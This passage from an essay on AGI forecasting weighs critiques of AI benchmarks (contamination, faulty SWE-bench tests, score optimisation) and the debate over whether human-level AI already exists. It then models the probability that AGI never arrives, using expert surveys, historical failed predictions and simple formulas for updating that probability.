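Landgrebe and Smith reply to the evidence from benchmarks that the tests themselves are unsound. They make three main complaints.

- **Contamination.** Models learn from text gathered across the web, which often includes the test questions and answers. In one study, commercial models could guess wrong answers that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to do without having seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all its forms.
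- **Faulty tests.** In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions.
- **Optimising for the score.** Once developers aim at a measure, it stops measuring what it used to, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried out many versions of a model and published only the best result.

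The last practice can inflate a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

The complaint about faulty tests partly weakens Landgrebe and Smith's own case, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is. The faults they cite affect 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that had never seen the answers might not score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. The two errors don't cancel out neatly, so the score means very little.

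A replacement test, SWE-bench Pro, gives Landgrebe and Smith more support. It includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, and leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop. New tests need checking too, and Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro.

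Scores can also depend on familiar wording. Bakshi cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others believe or intend. In another 2024 study, language models did substantially worse on such tests after researchers reworded the questions. Bakshi leaves open whether the models have this ability.

All this is a good reason to distrust any single score, especially on an old public test, but a much weaker reason to doubt the evidence as a whole. The games in ARC-AGI-3's private sets were new, and the Erdős problems that models solved in 2026 had no known answers that could have leaked. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about constantly renewed tests also looks weaker now that Astra has passed a test of secret, unfamiliar games. They could fairly answer that a game with fixed rules is nothing like the changing world they have in mind.

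They also admit that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They write that the flaws in SWE-bench Verified do not show "that capability is absent", and they accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more slowly. Their thesis therefore still rests on the argument from complex systems.

### Is human-level AI already here?

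In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models have human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that we judge other people's general intelligence by what they can do across many subjects, without examining their brains or expecting them to be good at everything. By the same standard, they argued, a system has general intelligence if it converses fluently, earns gold-medal scores at mathematics olympiads and helps with research. They thought doubters were demanding perfection, a humanlike mind, or abilities beyond those of any individual person.

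One of their examples was Turing's imitation game. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which they thought was the person. When the machine was GPT-4.5, they chose it 73% of the time. The result is impressive, but five minutes of small talk doesn't test much of what people can do.

Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that systems can give fluent answers and get high scores by matching statistical patterns, and that they still failed on unfamiliar problems. Marcus also co-wrote the ten-ability definition with many others, and GPT-5 scored only 57% on it. The work tests supported the critics at the time, since the best systems were finishing fewer than one in twenty of the Remote Labor Index projects. A month later, the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3.

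By September the critics could no longer use ARC-AGI-3 in this way. Much of the remaining dispute is about what "human-level" means. Chen and his colleagues are right that the term can't require one machine to equal every specialist. But if it means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, their claim was premature in February and probably still is. The best systems fail at most of the freelance projects, and the agents that attempted open-ended research in July did the engineering, but the experts rejected their papers. These systems also don't learn on the job as people do. A trainee accountant makes many mistakes in her first month, but by the end of the year she knows which clients send their receipts late and which of her manager's instructions to query.

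## How much probability should a forecaster give to "never"?

Someone who finds none of the arguments for "never" convincing may still suspect that one of them is right, or that somebody will find a better one. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving a share of probability, $q$, for the possibility that machines never reach human level, and spreading the rest over dates. Let $F(t)$ be the chance that AGI arrives by year $t$, supposing that it ever arrives. Then

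$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = (1-q)\,F(t)$$

If $F(2050)$ is 60%, a $q$ of 5% gives a 57% chance of AGI by 2050, and a $q$ of 30% gives 42%. So a small $q$ makes little difference to the forecast for any particular date. It matters more in the very long run, because the chance of AGI never rises above $1-q$.

The share $q$ must also include the chance that AGI is possible but nobody ever builds it, perhaps because of a lasting ban or a catastrophe. Arguments that AGI is impossible don't affect that part of $q$.

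### Working through one panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides figures to which this can be applied. In April and May the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its strict definition requires the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

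The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The experts also estimated when it would happen if it did, and multiplying their median answers by 80% gives a chance for each date:

| By | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall figures are approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 50% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does happen, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual overall chances for 2050 are 8%, 25% and about 86%, so the true median is 25%. With the individual answers, it is more accurate to multiply each person's two figures first and then take the median.

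The remaining 20% includes outcomes in which AGI is possible. It might arrive in 2130. A machine might have the ability but cost ten times as much as a person, or the panelists might still be arguing about whether it qualifies. A war or a ban might stop the work. Assuming the panel would not wrongly agree that AGI exists, these figures leave at most 20% for "never", and the true share could be close to zero.

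Forecasts about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results in 2025, because of such an error. One question had asked what share of panelists would choose a given scenario, but the first version presented the answers as the scenario's probability.

### Who says "never"?

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 researchers in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Someone who ticked it only for the 90% date meant that their confidence would never reach 90%, which implies a $q$ of more than 10% but not a belief that AGI is impossible.

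| Date for which they ticked "never" | Respondents | Implied $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2 (1.2%) | above 90% |
| 50% chance | 7 (4.1%) | above 50% |
| 90% chance | 28 (16.5%) | above 10% |

Only seven respondents thought "never" more likely than not, assuming science continued without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes AGI look a little more certain than the respondents thought it was.

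Committed sceptics may also have chosen not to take part. Only 31% of the people invited responded, and Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom urged 28 of the non-respondents by email to answer and got three more replies. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to be sure.

A much larger share chose "never" at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI. Of 123 people, 50 (41%) said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. "Every other aspect" sets a high standard, and some respondents may have been thinking of feelings. They also had to choose a single answer, so someone who gave "never" a 40% chance and divided the rest among the four time periods might well have chosen it. At the same conference, only 14% thought people would never understand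 the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

In the most recent poll, from October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that four of them (3.9%) thought nobody could achieve AGI, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

The largest surveys are less informative about $q$. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents one that the research project AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation,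 so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied.

The way AI Impacts combines answers can also hide doubts about whether AGI will ever come. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Such a curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the combined forecast gives "never" no probability, whatever the respondents believed. Doubt that AGI will ever come therefore looks like a belief that it will come late. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement.

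Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. A forecaster can learn from surveys that few researchers are confident of "never", but not whether $q$ should be 1% or 8%.

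### Doubting today's methods

Far more researchers doubt that current methods will produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. They answered before the advances of 2026, and some might answer differently now.

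The Cybernews poll put both questions to the same 103 people, and the results show that this doubt rarely means "never". About 54 thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and four thought it unachievable, so at least 50 thought a breakthrough was necessary but did not think AGI was impossible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts.

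Doubt about current methods mostly lowers $F(t)$ for the next few decades. It raises $q$ only to the extent that the forecaster also doubts that anyone will ever find another method. If she is 80% sure that current methods will fail, and gives a 5% chance that nothing else would ever work in that case, this adds only 4 percentage points to $q$.

### An argument that AGI will come

AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets out a case for the opposite conclusion. It concerns systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and greatly surpass them at some. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

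1. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit. Machines also escape some of the brain's constraints, such as a small energy supply and a head that has to fit through the birth canal.
3. So superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible, which strongly suggests that people could build it.
4. Current systems already do many of the things that human minds do, so modified versions of the same methods could probably match people.
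5. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market, so people will have strong reasons to build it.
6. Therefore somebody will probably build it.

AI Impacts has reservations about several steps. No single brain can do every job, so the first step relies on the whole human population as its example. AI Impacts also calls the step about incentives relatively uncertain, because the social or legal consequences of building such a system could outweigh the profits.

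Its most important reservation concerns the third step. The water in Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, so that arrangement is physically possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it. Nobody could record where all the water was, and tiny errors would soon make a copy diverge from the original. AI Impacts sees no sign that building an intelligent machine faces these difficulties. Landgrebe and Smith think it does, but many different programs might match people, whereas only one arrangement of the water would count as a success.

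A forecaster who cares only about human-level machines also doesn't need the second step. Most of the remaining risk is in inferring "people can build it" from "possible". The success of current systems makes that inference more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Failed predictions on both sides

Experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, and just as often about what is coming soon.

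| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1835 | Auguste Comte: people will never learn what the stars are made of | Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun in 1859 |
| 1933 | Ernest Rutherford: hopes of power from splitting atoms are "moonshine" | A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in 1942 |
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | It took 40 |
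| 1965 | Simon: within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | Machines were nowhere near this in 1985 |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, an astrophysicist: beating people at Go may take a hundred years or more | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: within five years, AI will do better than radiologists | Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2021 |

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied such predictions more systematically in 2012. They collected 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that over a third put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. (Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later traced another of their findings, that experts did no better than other people, to a spreadsheet error.)

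Some claims of impossibility have held up well. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and methods for squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians proved in the next century that the last three are impossible with ruler and compass, and no perpetual motion machine has ever worked. Each of these claims now rests on a proof or a well-tested law of physics. Comte and Rutherford had neither, and based their claims on what science could do in their day.

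Still, the cases in such lists don't give a success rate, because people remember the astronomer who declared flight impractical just before the Wright brothers flew and forget the engineers who correctly told an inventor that his engine would never run. Critics of AI collect broken promises just as selectively. For example, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Gary Marcus complained in a 2025 lecture of hearing for a quarter of a century that researchers would solve the remaining problems next year.

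An achievement can refute a claim of "never" and confirm a claim of "some day" at any time, but without a proof of impossibility, no amount of waiting can settle either claim the other way. A list of settled cases will therefore contain many refuted "nevers" even if most such claims are correct. It will also contain many refuted predictions with dates, because those can be shown false once the date passes.

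A fairer test would collect forecasts before anyone knows the result, and score all of them. Such evidence is recent and covers only short periods. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Within three weeks, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. But forecasters can also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which models scored lower than forecasters had expected. Neither result helps much in judging claims of "never", which nobody can score over one year.

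### When the proof may contain a mistake

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would make $q$ equal to 1, but a forecaster can't be certain that a proof is sound. Let $s$ be the probability that it is, and let $q_0$ be the probability of "never" if it isn't. Then

$$q = s + (1-s)\,q_0$$

A proof may contain a mathematical error, or it may be correct but concern something other than what people want to build. So $s$ is the probability that the mathematics is correct multiplied by the probability that, if so, it applies.

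Both kinds of failure have misled experts for years. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that physicists took to rule out any theory in which quantum particles have definite hidden properties. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that one of its assumptions was unjustified, but few people noticed, and in 1952 David Bohm published a working theory of the kind thought impossible. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert correctly proved that simple one-layer networks can't do certain tasks. They also guessed that adding layers wouldn't help, which turned out to be badly wrong.

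The theorem of van Rooij and her colleagues about learning from human behaviour can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that the mathematics is correct, gives a 2% chance that it applies to human-level machines, and sets $q_0$ at 4%. Then $s$ is 1.9% and $q$ is about 5.8%. If a computer confirmed every line of the proof, $q$ would rise only to 5.9%. But if someone answered Guerzhoy's objection so well that the chance of the theorem applying rose to 50%, $q$ would rise to about 50%. Finding out whether the theorem applies to human-level machines is therefore much more important than checking the proof.

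A large number of arguments for "never" adds less support than it may seem to. If there are five and each has a 1% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is at most 5%. That chance is lower if several depend on the same doubtful step, such as inferring "no possible method" from "no known method".

There may also be a barrier that nobody has thought of. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey recalls David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem. The respondent did not think the theorem was a barrier to AI, but Hilbert's case shows that a barrier can arise unexpectedly. This is a good reason not to set $q_0$ at zero.

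To defend a $q$ of 30% when $q_0$ is 5%, a forecaster would need to believe there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the arguments for impossibility is sound. That is very hard to justify, given the gaps that critics have found in them. About 5% seems reasonable for impossibility of every kind, including barriers that nobody has thought of. How much to add for bans and catastrophes depends on politics and war, which philosophers of mind are no better at predicting than anyone else.

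### What should change the number?

Each year that passes without AGI should raise $q$. Take a forecaster who accepts the 2026 panel's overall figures and assigns "never" 10 of the 20 points left after 2100. If 2050 comes without AGI, she removes the 40 points she had given to earlier dates, and "never" then has 10 of the remaining 60, or 17%. If AGI still hasn't arrived, that share rises to 10 of 40, or 25%, by 2065 and to half by 2100. A long wait is much stronger evidence for "never" if developers have kept spending heavily and tried many different methods than if they have simply lost interest.

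For any other observation, she has to compare how likely it was if AGI is impossible with how likely it was if AGI will come. Suppose again that her $q$ is 10%, so the odds on "never" are 1 to 9. A result that was four times as likely if AGI will come as if it is impossible would change the odds to 1 to 36 and lower $q$ to about 2.7%. Few results are that informative. A win at another board game, for example, was about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change $q$.

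A machine's success is stronger evidence if an argument ruled it out. Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, for instance, should reduce a forecaster's confidence in arguments that machines can't cope with anything new. The scores should not affect her view of an argument that didn't make that prediction, and they can't reduce the part of $q$ she reserved for bans.

Announcements that AGI has arrived should change $q$ very little. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made such claims in September, neither gave a definition or a test. A much better reason to lower $q$ would be a machine that started an ordinary office job with no special preparation and, after a year, had learned it about as well as a new employee would. If machines still couldn't do that after decades of well-funded attempts by many methods,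 $q$ should go up.
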